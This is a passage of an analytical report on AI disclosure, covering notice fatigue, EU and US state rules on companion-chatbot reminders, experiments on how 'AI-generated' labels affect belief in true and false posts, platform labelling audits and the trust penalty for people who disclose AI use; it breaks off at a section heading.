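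Over-warning increases the attention a user spends for each useful notice. A user who sees twenty notices a day sees 7,300 a year. Suppose ten of those would change what she does, for example by revealing that the investment adviser in a video is synthetic. At about two seconds per notice, she spends about 24 minutes for each useful one. If rules or product designers removed half of the trivial notices, that would fall to about 12 minutes. Either is a small amount of time to spend saving her pension, but a lot to spend avoiding a mildly misleading advertisement. She cannot tell in advance which notices will be useful, and she keeps learning from the other 7,290 that she can ignore notices.

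### How quickly people stop seeing a warning

Computer security has the best measurements of habituation, because software has been interrupting people with warnings for decades. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. They reported that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown, held people's attention considerably better.

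A drop in brain activity doesn't necessarily mean that people behave less safely, and a single scanner session lasts only about an hour. Vance, Anderson and colleagues addressed both problems in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They first used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight, when people saw none. In a three-week field experiment, participants then installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the standard warnings less and less, but compliance with warnings whose appearance changed fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

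Fatigue is most worrying when familiarity with one message weakens the response to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), by the same group, found evidence of this effect. People who had grown used to frequent notifications unrelated to security paid less attention to a one-off security warning that looked similar. If a chatbot's routine banner has the same box, colour and button as a fraud alert, people who are used to dismissing the banner may dismiss the alert too.

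Fatigue is not inevitable, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million real warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users heeded most warnings of malware and phishing, overriding about a tenth of Firefox's and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they overrode 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that a site's security certificate could not be verified, against about a third of Firefox's. Some of those users were probably right, since many certificate errors come from badly configured sites rather than attacks. Still, such a large gap between two browsers suggests that design matters a good deal.

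Felt and several colleagues later redesigned the Chrome warning and described the result in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). Nearly 30% more of all users stayed safe, because the new page made the safe choice visually prominent and the risky one harder to find. The team admitted that it had failed to make the warning well understood, so people can evidently follow a warning without understanding it.

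That success does not carry over easily to an identity notice. A browser warning is fairly rare, blocks the page, identifies a danger and offers a way to avoid it. "You are chatting with an AI" appears in every session and contains no particular danger or recommended action for a good design to emphasize. In these respects it looks more like a cookie banner, the request for consent to tracking shown on European websites.

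Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, compares AI labels to cookie banners and predicts that people will stop paying attention to them too. He cites experiments in which many people came to accept cookies on every site, and in which the banner's design and the effort of refusing largely determined their choice. The analogy is imperfect because visitors must click a cookie banner before they can read the page, and part of their fatigue is irritation at the obstacle. An AI badge in the corner requires no action, which makes it less annoying but also easier to overlook.

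There is very little direct evidence on fatigue with AI notices. Irfan argues from cookie banners and general research on warnings, and the experiments on identity notices mostly measured people's first encounter with one. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to show people AI notices over weeks, at realistic rates, and then test whether they still noticed an important one. It is reasonable to expect people to habituate to AI notices, since they habituate to so many other things, but we don't know how quickly this would happen or how much harm it would do.

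### One notice or many

The European Commission tries to allow for this in its non-binding guidelines of July 2026. It warns of banner blindness and accepts one prominent notice as enough in most cases, but it also lists situations that are likely to need periodic reminders. These include chatbots that talk with children, elderly people or people with disabilities, long conversations in which users may be distressed or at risk of addiction-like behaviour, and advice on money, insurance, law or health. The list also includes AI companions, chatbots designed for a continuing personal relationship, because users may become emotionally dependent on them. The guidelines set no interval between reminders.

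Read literally, the exceptions could apply in more cases than the rule. Any chatbot open to the public will sometimes talk with a child or an elderly person, and general-purpose chatbots constantly answer questions about health and money. A cautious provider might well remind everyone regularly, which would produce the habituation the Commission wants to avoid.

The Commission also recommends standardised icons and wording, because people recognise them with less effort, and Irfan wants standardisation for similar reasons. But in Anderson and Vance's experiments, people stopped looking at security warnings because they looked the same each time. The recommendation and the experiments can both be right if notices are used for different purposes. A small permanent badge that people consult when they wonder about something should always look the same, while a warning meant to interrupt them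 should be rare and look different from the badge.

The most promising item in the guidelines, and perhaps the least conspicuous, requires a provider to make sure that the system discloses what it is whenever a user asks or the conversation suggests that the user is confused about it. A notice given at that moment tells the user something they didn't know, without showing everyone else another notice.

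### The three-hour reminder

American states have relied more on timed notices. Twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve laws require a clear statement that the user is communicating with an AI system. Some require a notice only at the outset, while others require repeated or permanent notices, often with stricter terms for minors. Only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by that date, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

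New York and California both set a three-hour interval for chatbot reminders, but their rules protect different people. The terms below come from the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of Senate Bill 243.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | All users, though no more than once a day | Users the operator knows to be minors; others only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human |
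| Recurring reminder | All users, at least every three hours of continuing interaction | Known minors, by default, at least every three hours of continuing interaction |
| What it must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human, and the user should take a break |

California's lawmakers narrowed their rule before passing it. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required the three-hour reminder for every user. The final law no longer does, and it also excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. An adult in Los Angeles who knows that her companion is software may therefore never receive a notice, while an adult in New York must receive one every day she uses a companion chatbot.

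These intervals are too long to cause much fatigue by themselves. Someone in New York who talks to a companion for an hour each evening sees one notice a day, and someone who talks for seven hours without stopping sees three. A Californian teenager who chats for two hours after school never reaches the reminder. The rule mainly affects the heaviest users, who worry lawmakers most. Even they may miss reminders, because New York's law does not define when one interaction ends and the next begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out. If a short break restarts the clock, someone could talk to a companion for eight and a half hours, in three sessions of two hours and fifty minutes, and see only the day's opening notice.

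### Could a reminder hurt a lonely user?

Supporters of recurring reminders may accept that users already know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores grants that "you know it's an AI" but says people come to treat it as human anyway. He thinks a reminder interrupts the growth of feelings and attachment. On this view, the notice serves more as a pause than as information, so it can be useful even if it tells users nothing new.

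Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or even harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they start from several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached even though they knew their companions were not human. There is therefore little reason to expect that reminders would weaken the attachment.

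They then describe two ways a reminder could do harm. First, people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip about them. Reminding them that it is a machine might encourage them to confide more, which deepens closeness. Second, the reminder might cause pain. People who get real comfort from a chatbot can be saddened to think that it is not a person, and someone who already feels isolated may feel more so when told that her one source of support is not human. In the most extreme case, the researchers warn, a reminder that the companion exists in another reality could feed suicidal thoughts. They point to a young person's last message, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

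The claim that users already know they are talking to an AI is well supported, and it fits the finding that identity notices barely changed how persuasive text chatbots were. The claim about confiding is more speculative. If people already know, a reminder cannot give them a new reason to confide. It could only bring the old reason to mind, and whether that matters would have to be tested. The final message shows how intense such an attachment can become, but not that a reminder played any part in the death. The argument about distress seems the most plausible of the three, but it applies only at certain moments. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and they do not oppose reminders altogether.

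Experiments on companion chatbots offer only indirect evidence on the dispute. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships overall. But participants who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more, and people with a stronger wish for social connection tended to see it that way. This gives Bores some support, since a reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might reduce its influence. However, Guingrich and Graziano did not vary how human the chatbot seemed, so the link may reflect differences between participants. Participants also chatted for only ten minutes a day, far less than three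 hours at a stretch.

A larger experiment casts some doubt on the idea that confiding leads to dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports on 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Conversations on personal topics tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, though slightly more loneliness. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. However, talking about personal matters is not quite the same as confiding a secret.

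*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) comes nearest to testing disclosure. It measured loneliness before and after a 15-minute conversation, with some participants talking to a chatbot presented as an AI and others to one acting as a human. This comparison can show whether knowing that the chatbot is an AI reduces the comfort it gives, but not what happens when a notice interrupts someone who has known for months. Kleinert and colleagues' finding that an AI label reduced feelings of closeness has the same limitation, because their participants were meeting a new partner.

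None of these experiments tested a recurring reminder, so the claims that reminders hurt isolated users or protect them are both still hypotheses. According to Michigan State University (2026), researchers don't yet know how reminders affect emotional dependence or how best to phrase them, so legislators chose the three-hour interval without that knowledge.

A notice every three hours wastes a few seconds if reminders do nothing, but if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, it harms a small number of very vulnerable people. A fixed schedule is poorly suited to avoiding that harm because it doesn't depend on what the user has just written. New York's law requires a notice at least every three hours and makes no exception for a user in distress. The European Commission also recommends periodic reminders for AI companions, which the two researchers consider the most dangerous setting for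 them. But it also mentions "context-aware disclosures", which would let a provider delay a reminder for a few minutes or word it more gently.

### From reminders to rules on conduct

Another criticism is that the reminder doesn't change how the chatbot behaves. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a 2026 editorial, imagines a distressed teenager who turns to a companion chatbot late at night because it seems easier to reach than a parent or a doctor. The editorial argues that her safety depends on how the system responds and what it leaves out, and that current rules favour documents over proof that the system behaves well. SB 243 goes somewhat further than this suggests. It forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

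Legislators have since moved further towards regulating conduct. On 10 September 2026, California enacted Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, where SB 243 only suggests a break, and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. New York followed on 28 October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, it prohibits 12 behaviours towards minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships.

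Rules on conduct also have drawbacks. To comply with New York's new law, an operator must either remove the restricted features for everyone or find out which users are adults, so adults may face age checks. The operator must also distinguish encouragement from flattery. A reminder requires neither, which helps explain why lawmakers turned to reminders first.

The data operators must report will not settle whether reminders work. From July 2027, SB 243 requires them to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how users reacted to the three-hour notice. A proper trial would randomly assign people to reminders on a fixed schedule, reminders timed to avoid moments of distress, or no reminders, and would track their loneliness, dependence and hours of use for several months. An operator could not lawfully withhold the reminder from a comparison group in New York,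 but could do so in California with adults who know they are talking to a machine, because SB 243 requires no recurring notice for them.

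## "AI-generated" labels on posts and images

An AI label on a picture indicates how it was made, not whether its caption is true. A newspaper can illustrate an accurate report with a synthetic picture, and a fraudster can put a false caption under a genuine photograph. Lawmakers still expect labels to reduce misinformation, and many viewers treat them as a judgment about whether the claim is true. As a result, people doubt true claims because the picture has a label and believe false claims because it doesn't. Experiments have found both effects, but they are small, and some of the apparent error is reasonable inference.

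### Why viewers read origin as truth

A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because someone had to be there to take it. If the picture is labeled AI-generated, a viewer loses that reason to believe the caption, but she would be wrong to conclude from the label that there was no flood. She should consider other evidence, such as who posted the picture and whether anyone else reports the flood.

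This mistake is easy to make on social media. People typically spend only a few seconds on a post (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*), and a label is a quick substitute for checking. Viewers may also see no honest reason to illustrate real news with a synthetic image, or may dislike AI and extend that dislike to the claim.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues first discussed labels with 18 people from the United States and the EU in five online focus groups. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Half of the participants said they would view labeled content more negatively. Most wanted labels on all AI images, partly because they expected problems if only some had them.

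### Twenty-four posts, true and false

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people from the United States and the EU posts in which the origin of the image and the truth of the claim varied independently. They did this because an experiment that uses only misleading AI images cannot show whether labels improve people's judgement. In such an experiment, a label that makes people think harder and a label that makes them reject everything would both reduce belief.

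Each participant judged 24 posts, six each of four kinds. One AI image accompanied a false claim that migrants had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, and another accompanied a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series. One genuine photograph illustrated a false report of an unknown species at Chernobyl. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw wrong or missing labels on two of the six posts of each kind.

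The results largely fit the idea that people used labels as a substitute for judgement. If they did, they should have believed labelled claims less and unlabelled claims more, whether or not the claims were true. If labels instead made people more careful in general, their judgement should have improved on every kind of post. If labels made them examine labelled posts more closely, their judgement should have improved on posts with AI images.

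| Image | Claim | Effect of introducing labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | More people correctly rejected the claim |
| AI-made | True | Fewer people believed the claim |
| Human-made | False | More people believed the claim |
| Human-made | True | No detectable change |

Labels only slightly increased how often participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images, from 82.1% to 84.9%. They did not change how confident participants were. Participants still relied on labels when a third of the labels were wrong, at least for AI images. For human-made images with false labels, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

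Accuracy on one kind of post can mislead, because someone who rejects everything will be right about every false claim. The researchers therefore also measured sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The formula is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims she believes, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. Someone who believes 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones scores about 2.

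Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two label groups combined. Both scores are low, and the difference is tiny. Given how strongly participants leaned towards disbelief, a score of 0.47 corresponds to believing roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and a score of 0.41 to roughly 40% and 25%. The *p*-value of 0.046 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that labels made judgement worse, but there was no sign that they improved it overall.

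The study's design may make labels look less useful than they are in practice. Half of the AI images accompanied true claims, so the label provided no information about truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough AI images with true claims on fact-checking sites and had to rewrite the captions of false posts. Such sites naturally collect falsehoods, but most news agencies also avoid realistic AI images for now. If AI images in a real feed mostly accompany false claims, a viewer who treats the label as a warning will usually be right. The label will become a less reliable warning as honest publishers use more AI images.

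The instructions may also have encouraged people to rely on labels, because they described the task as identifying posts with false claims, and someone looking for false claims will naturally take a label as a hint. Outside an experiment, many people will scroll past a post without judging its claim, so labels could have less influence or more.

Even so, 75.7% of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms, while 13.5% did not. Among those who had seen only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images. Users could therefore suspect a platform of missing AI images even if it labeled everything correctly.

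### Articles and health messages

Labels on text also reduce belief in accurate material. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this in mid-2024 on 3,861 British adults. The sample came from randomly selected addresses, so it represents the population better than the volunteer online panels used in most research on labels. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC web page. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated it.

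The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. But it had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on general concern about online misinformation. This agrees with the earlier finding that AI labels did not reduce the persuasive effect of political messages.

Some of the penalty may come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Wang and colleagues first gave half of participants a short explanation of the technology and its use in journalism. The penalty was about 0.16 points smaller among those who read it, which implies a fall from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08, although the researchers had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were unsure. The penalty may well be smaller now that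 far more people use it.

In public health, a label can affect what people learn as well as what they believe. For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a conference paper from August 2025, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real Instagram messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four, so any difference between groups came from the disclosure, not the quality of the messages.

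People rated messages with an AI label 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale and answered fewer questions about them correctly. The paper describes this as 17% less information retained, which appears to overstate the loss, because the figure seems to come from a statistical model in which disclosure lowered the odds of a correct answer by 17%. Participants averaged 6.32 correct answers out of eight, or 79%. Reducing the odds by 17% lowers that to about 76%, a loss of about a quarter of a question.

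A loss that small could still matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people. The badge itself probably did not distract participants, because another group saw a similar badge saying that no AI had been involved and learned as much as people who saw no badge. Long and colleagues suggest that people process a message less deeply once they believe AI produced it. Disclosure did not affect how often participants clicked for more information.

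Trust in the CDC fell by only 0.01 points on a seven-point scale when the label appeared with the messages. Another group saw the messages without a label and then read that, according to news reports, the agency had used AI and decided not to disclose it. Their trust was 0.51 points lower than that of people who had heard nothing about AI. The story combined late disclosure, exposure by outsiders and deliberate concealment, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Still, an agency that expects to be found out has good reason to disclose early and accept a slightly less effective message.

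Labels can also make false posts more credible. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight posts about food and health, half of them true and half false. GPT-4 had written all of the posts, and a random selection carried a red notice saying so. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false ones. This may be because the researchers had chosen true posts that seemed credible in a pretest and false ones that seemed doubtful. A notice that made readers less sure of their own judgement would have pulled both ratings towards the middle. Favourable attitudes to AI in China may also have contributed. The Western image experiment showed no similar increase in the credibility of false claims.

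### The implied authenticity effect

The label experiments on images also show how labels affect unlabeled content. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without warnings, presumably because they assumed someone had checked those too. The researchers called this the implied truth effect.

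Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for a similar effect with AI images. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, mostly about politics. Six had AI-made or AI-altered images, and six had genuine photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images carried either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label. For each post, participants judged whether the event shown had really happened.

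Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spillover to unlabelled images raised their perceived authenticity by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The 95% interval for that rise is 0.006 to 0.031, so the effect is small even at the upper end.

Whether this rise is a cost depends on which images gained credibility. The increase was 0.024 and statistically significant for genuine photographs, compared with 0.011 and not significant for unlabelled AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to establish a difference between the two. But if the pattern is real, most of the spillover helped people recognise real events.

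This helps explain the contrast with Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who found that labels increased belief in false claims paired with human-made images. The German experiment contained no genuine photographs with false captions, so greater trust in real photographs could only improve judgement. On social media, people often present real photographs out of context or crop them deceptively. Such pictures correctly carry no AI label, but a viewer who takes the missing label as confirmation of the caption will be deceived.

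The evidence for a spillover is reasonably good, but the cause of the spillover is less clear. Viewers may assume that the platform labels all false content, not just AI-generated content, in which case they need an explanation of what the label covers. They may also worry so much about AI that they pay less attention to older kinds of deception, a possibility that Höltervennhoff and colleagues raise. In that case, they need a reminder that genuine photographs can mislead too.

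### The arithmetic of missing labels

It is reasonable to trust an unlabelled image somewhat more once labels exist. How much more depends on how many AI images have labels. Suppose a share *p* of all images is AI-made, platforms label a share *c* of those, and no human-made image receives a label by mistake. The probability that an unlabelled image is AI-made is then

*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*).

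The share of unlabelled images that are AI-made is the number of unlabelled AI images divided by the number of all unlabelled images. If 400 of 1,000 images are AI-made and platforms label 30% of those 400, then 120 images have labels and 880 do not. Of those 880, 280 are AI-made, or 32%. If platforms label 90% of the AI images instead, 640 images have no label, and 40 of them are AI-made, or 6%.

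| Share of AI images with a label | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made, if 10% of all images are | The same, if 40% of all images are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| 14% | 9% | 36% |
| 30% | 7% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 67% | 4% | 18% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

If 30% of AI-made images are labelled, a missing label is almost useless as evidence that an image is authentic. It lowers the chance that the image is AI-made from 40% to 32%, so a viewer who treats unlabelled images as authentic will be wrong about nearly one in three. If 90% are labelled, she will be wrong about one in sixteen.

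The same formula applies to the German experiment. Half of its images were AI-made and half of those had labels, so a third of the unlabelled images were AI-made, compared with half of all images in the group without labels. A viewer who knew this would have had good reason to trust unlabelled images considerably more. Participants trusted them only slightly more, so on average they did not overreact. However, they could not know how many labels were missing, and neither can people on real platforms.

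The formula also assumes that every AI image is equally likely to be labelled, but people who want to deceive will avoid labels if they can. Suppose 360 of the 400 AI images come from honest users and 40 from fraudsters, and that labels reach 95% of the honest images but only 10% of the fraudulent ones. Overall coverage is then about 87%, but 36 of the 54 unlabelled AI images are fraudulent. Fraudulent images make up 4% of the whole feed and 5.5% of the unlabelled part. In this example, a missing label makes an image less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be an AI-made fraud.

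Another problem is that human-made images can be wrongly labeled as AI-generated. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after users complained that the original label appeared on images they regarded as their own work. In focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people worried that artists would be accused of faking their work, and one group feared that false labels on historical photographs could make people doubt past events, including the Holocaust. But in the survey, only 17.4% of participants thought a false label on a human-made image was worse than a missing label on an AI-generated one, while 33.6% thought the missing label was worse and 47.5% thought them equally bad.

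### How much AI content platforms label

Platforms have left most AI-generated content unlabelled. In an audit published in October 2025, the news outlet Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

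A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026 and used more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Many of the failures came from poor coordination between the companies that make the tools and those that run the platforms. A platform can automatically recognise an AI image if the file contains metadata that the platform can read. The main industry standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record of a file's origin and editing history. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. However, some images from Meta AI, which records their origin in a different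 metadata field, were labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube.

These audits probably overstate how much deceptive material gets labeled. Indicator used mainstream tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have promised to mark their tools' output. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no metadata, or remove the metadata by taking a screenshot. The research group AI Forensics avoided this problem by examining existing posts in search results. It found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with synthetic images. On Instagram the share was 23%, but the sample was only 13 posts, three of which had labels.

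A platform can also put a label where few people will see it. On YouTube, most AI labels appear in inconspicuous places such as the expanded video description. If viewers know that the platform labels AI content but rarely notice the labels, an inconspicuous label has the same effect as no label.

The situation has changed somewhat since March. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that Meta began to label AI-made advertisements automatically on 1 June 2026, and that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos. That total doesn't show what share of AI videos TikTok labels, because nobody knows how many it has missed. The EU's marking duty now covers older generative systems too, so platforms should have more marks to detect if they preserve them. A new audit would show how much the law has helped.

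Coverage, the share of AI images that platforms label, determines whether labels reduce or increase belief in AI images overall. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest combining their results with an estimate of coverage to weigh the benefits of labels against the drawbacks. In a rough version of that calculation, each labelled AI image loses 0.09 points of perceived authenticity and each unlabelled one gains 0.019, so labels reduce belief overall once platforms label more than about 17% of AI images. By this measure, labels were worthwhile on every platform in the March audit except Instagram.

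That threshold is only a guide. The spillover was measured in a feed where half of the AI images had labels, and people who rarely see labels may draw weaker conclusions from their absence. Using the smaller estimate for unlabelled AI images alone, 0.011, would lower the threshold to about 11%. The calculation also treats all false beliefs as equally harmful, although a fake investment video can do far more damage than a fake picture of a sunset. It leaves out the benefit of greater trust in genuine photographs.

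### Labels about harm

If people read labels as judgements about truth, one answer is to label misleading content instead of AI-made content. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two approaches in late 2023 by showing each of 7,579 Americans one post with a misleading AI image. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned of possible harm.

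All the labels reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "Manipulated" by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not statistically significant. In the second, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

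A warning about harm could in principle spare honest users of AI, because a platform would have no reason to put it on an accurate post. Wittenberg and colleagues could not test this, since all of their images were misleading. The German results are less favourable to the idea, because the "Misleading" and "AI-generated" labels had practically the same effect. This may be because the smaller text under both labels mentioned AI, or because people treat any label as a general signal to be careful.

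Labels about harm also require someone to decide what is misleading. A detector or metadata tag can establish an image's origin, but judging its message usually takes a fact-checker, whom many users may regard as biased, and the post spreads unlabelled while the fact-checker works. People could also draw a stronger conclusion from a missing harm warning than from a missing AI label, since it seems to imply that someone examined the post and found nothing wrong. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments with fact-checking labels, the spillover was about a third of the direct effect, compared with a fifth for the AI labels in Germany. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the type of label, but it gives no reason to expect harm warnings to solve the problem.

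### A few words beside the icon

To make AI labels easier to understand, the European Commission offers a basic icon for general use, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that the icons are optional and that using them does not by itself prove compliance with the law. The Commission tested them with users in several member states, according to ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator. People recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it, and PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* reports improvement on all measures.

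This is useful evidence that words help people understand what an icon stands for. But the side effects arise later, when people decide what the label implies about the claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used the words "AI-Generated" instead of an icon and told participants what the label meant, but the label still led them to doubt true claims.

More informative wording might help at that later stage. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated, even true ones, largely because they assume that AI did all the work. Long and colleagues report that the penalty disappeared when a definition explained that AI had only helped, for example by improving clarity. Changing a single word was not enough in the health experiment, where messages "edited" by AI were no more credible than messages "generated" by it. This suggests that the Commission's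 distinction between generated and modified content may not protect lightly edited work from suspicion.

A label could also state that it concerns origin, not accuracy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to teach users this distinction, but note that researchers still need to test whether such teaching prevents the side effects. In the British experiment, a few sentences about generative AI removed roughly two-thirds of the accuracy penalty, which gives some grounds for optimism. But participants read those sentences as part of a survey. A user who spends a few seconds on a post is unlikely to read a paragraph about its label, so a platform would probably have to explain the labels once, when people first see them.

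### Marking authentic content

Platforms could also label genuine photographs. If a camera signs each picture when it is taken, a platform can verify the signature and label the picture as authentic. YouTube already adds a "Captured with a camera" notice to some videos when C2PA metadata supports it. With both kinds of label in use, people would have less need to interpret a missing one, because an image could be marked as AI-made, marked as authentic, or of unknown origin.

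There is some evidence that this would work. In one experiment, Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" label to some true headlines, and it eliminated the implied truth effect. Once readers could see which headlines had passed a check, they apparently stopped assuming that unmarked ones had too. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" label in the same way.

Positive marks also address excessive scepticism, which AI labels may worsen. Participants in the 24-post experiment rejected true claims more readily than they accepted false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 papers that found the same tendency in judgements about news. If people already doubt too much, helping them recognise reliable material may be more useful than another warning.

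However, a camera's signature proves less than "Verified" did in the headline experiment. It shows where the image came from but not whether the caption is true. Someone could present an authenticated photograph of an old flood as today's, and the mark would make the lie more convincing. Many genuine pictures would also lack a mark because they are old, come from cameras that do not sign their files, or have passed through a platform that strips metadata. If viewers began to treat unmarked images as fake, they could be less likely to believe a witness with an ordinary phone.

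## People who must admit using AI in their work

An AI label on a stranger's picture mostly changes what viewers believe about the picture. When teachers, designers or researchers have to say that AI helped with their work, the notice also changes what people think of them. Employers, universities, journals and clients impose most of these requirements, and few come from Article 50.

### The trust penalty

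In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people and firms that disclosed using AI consistently earned less trust than those that did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that she used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed using it 20% less.

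Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed its output. Participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust in the person disclosing, but they still lost some. Algorithm aversion did not fully explain the effect, so participants were judging the person as well as the tool.

People who disclosed using AI were penalized whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though someone legally required to disclose can point to the rule. The penalty appeared even when participants already knew that AI was involved, whereas notices identifying text chatbots as AI had no effect on people who already knew. Perhaps this is because a chatbot's notice doesn't call anyone's conduct into question.

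Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through a detector, than when the person admitted it.

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy, the perception that conduct is proper for its setting. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she has begun to screen job applicants with ChatGPT. The 76 who had concerns explained them in writing. Some found the practice unusual. Others thought she was "taking the easy route" or doubted that the decisions still reflected her own judgement. A second experiment supported a sequence in which disclosure makes the work seem atypical, which makes the person seem less committed and less authentic, and so less trustworthy.

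The written answers are weaker evidence than the experiment. The researchers had defined each kind of legitimacy before asking about it, which steered the answers, and the other 54 people had no concerns to explain. The order of the steps also rests partly on theory. If it is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, unless people come to see it as both normal and lazy.

### More detail in a news notice

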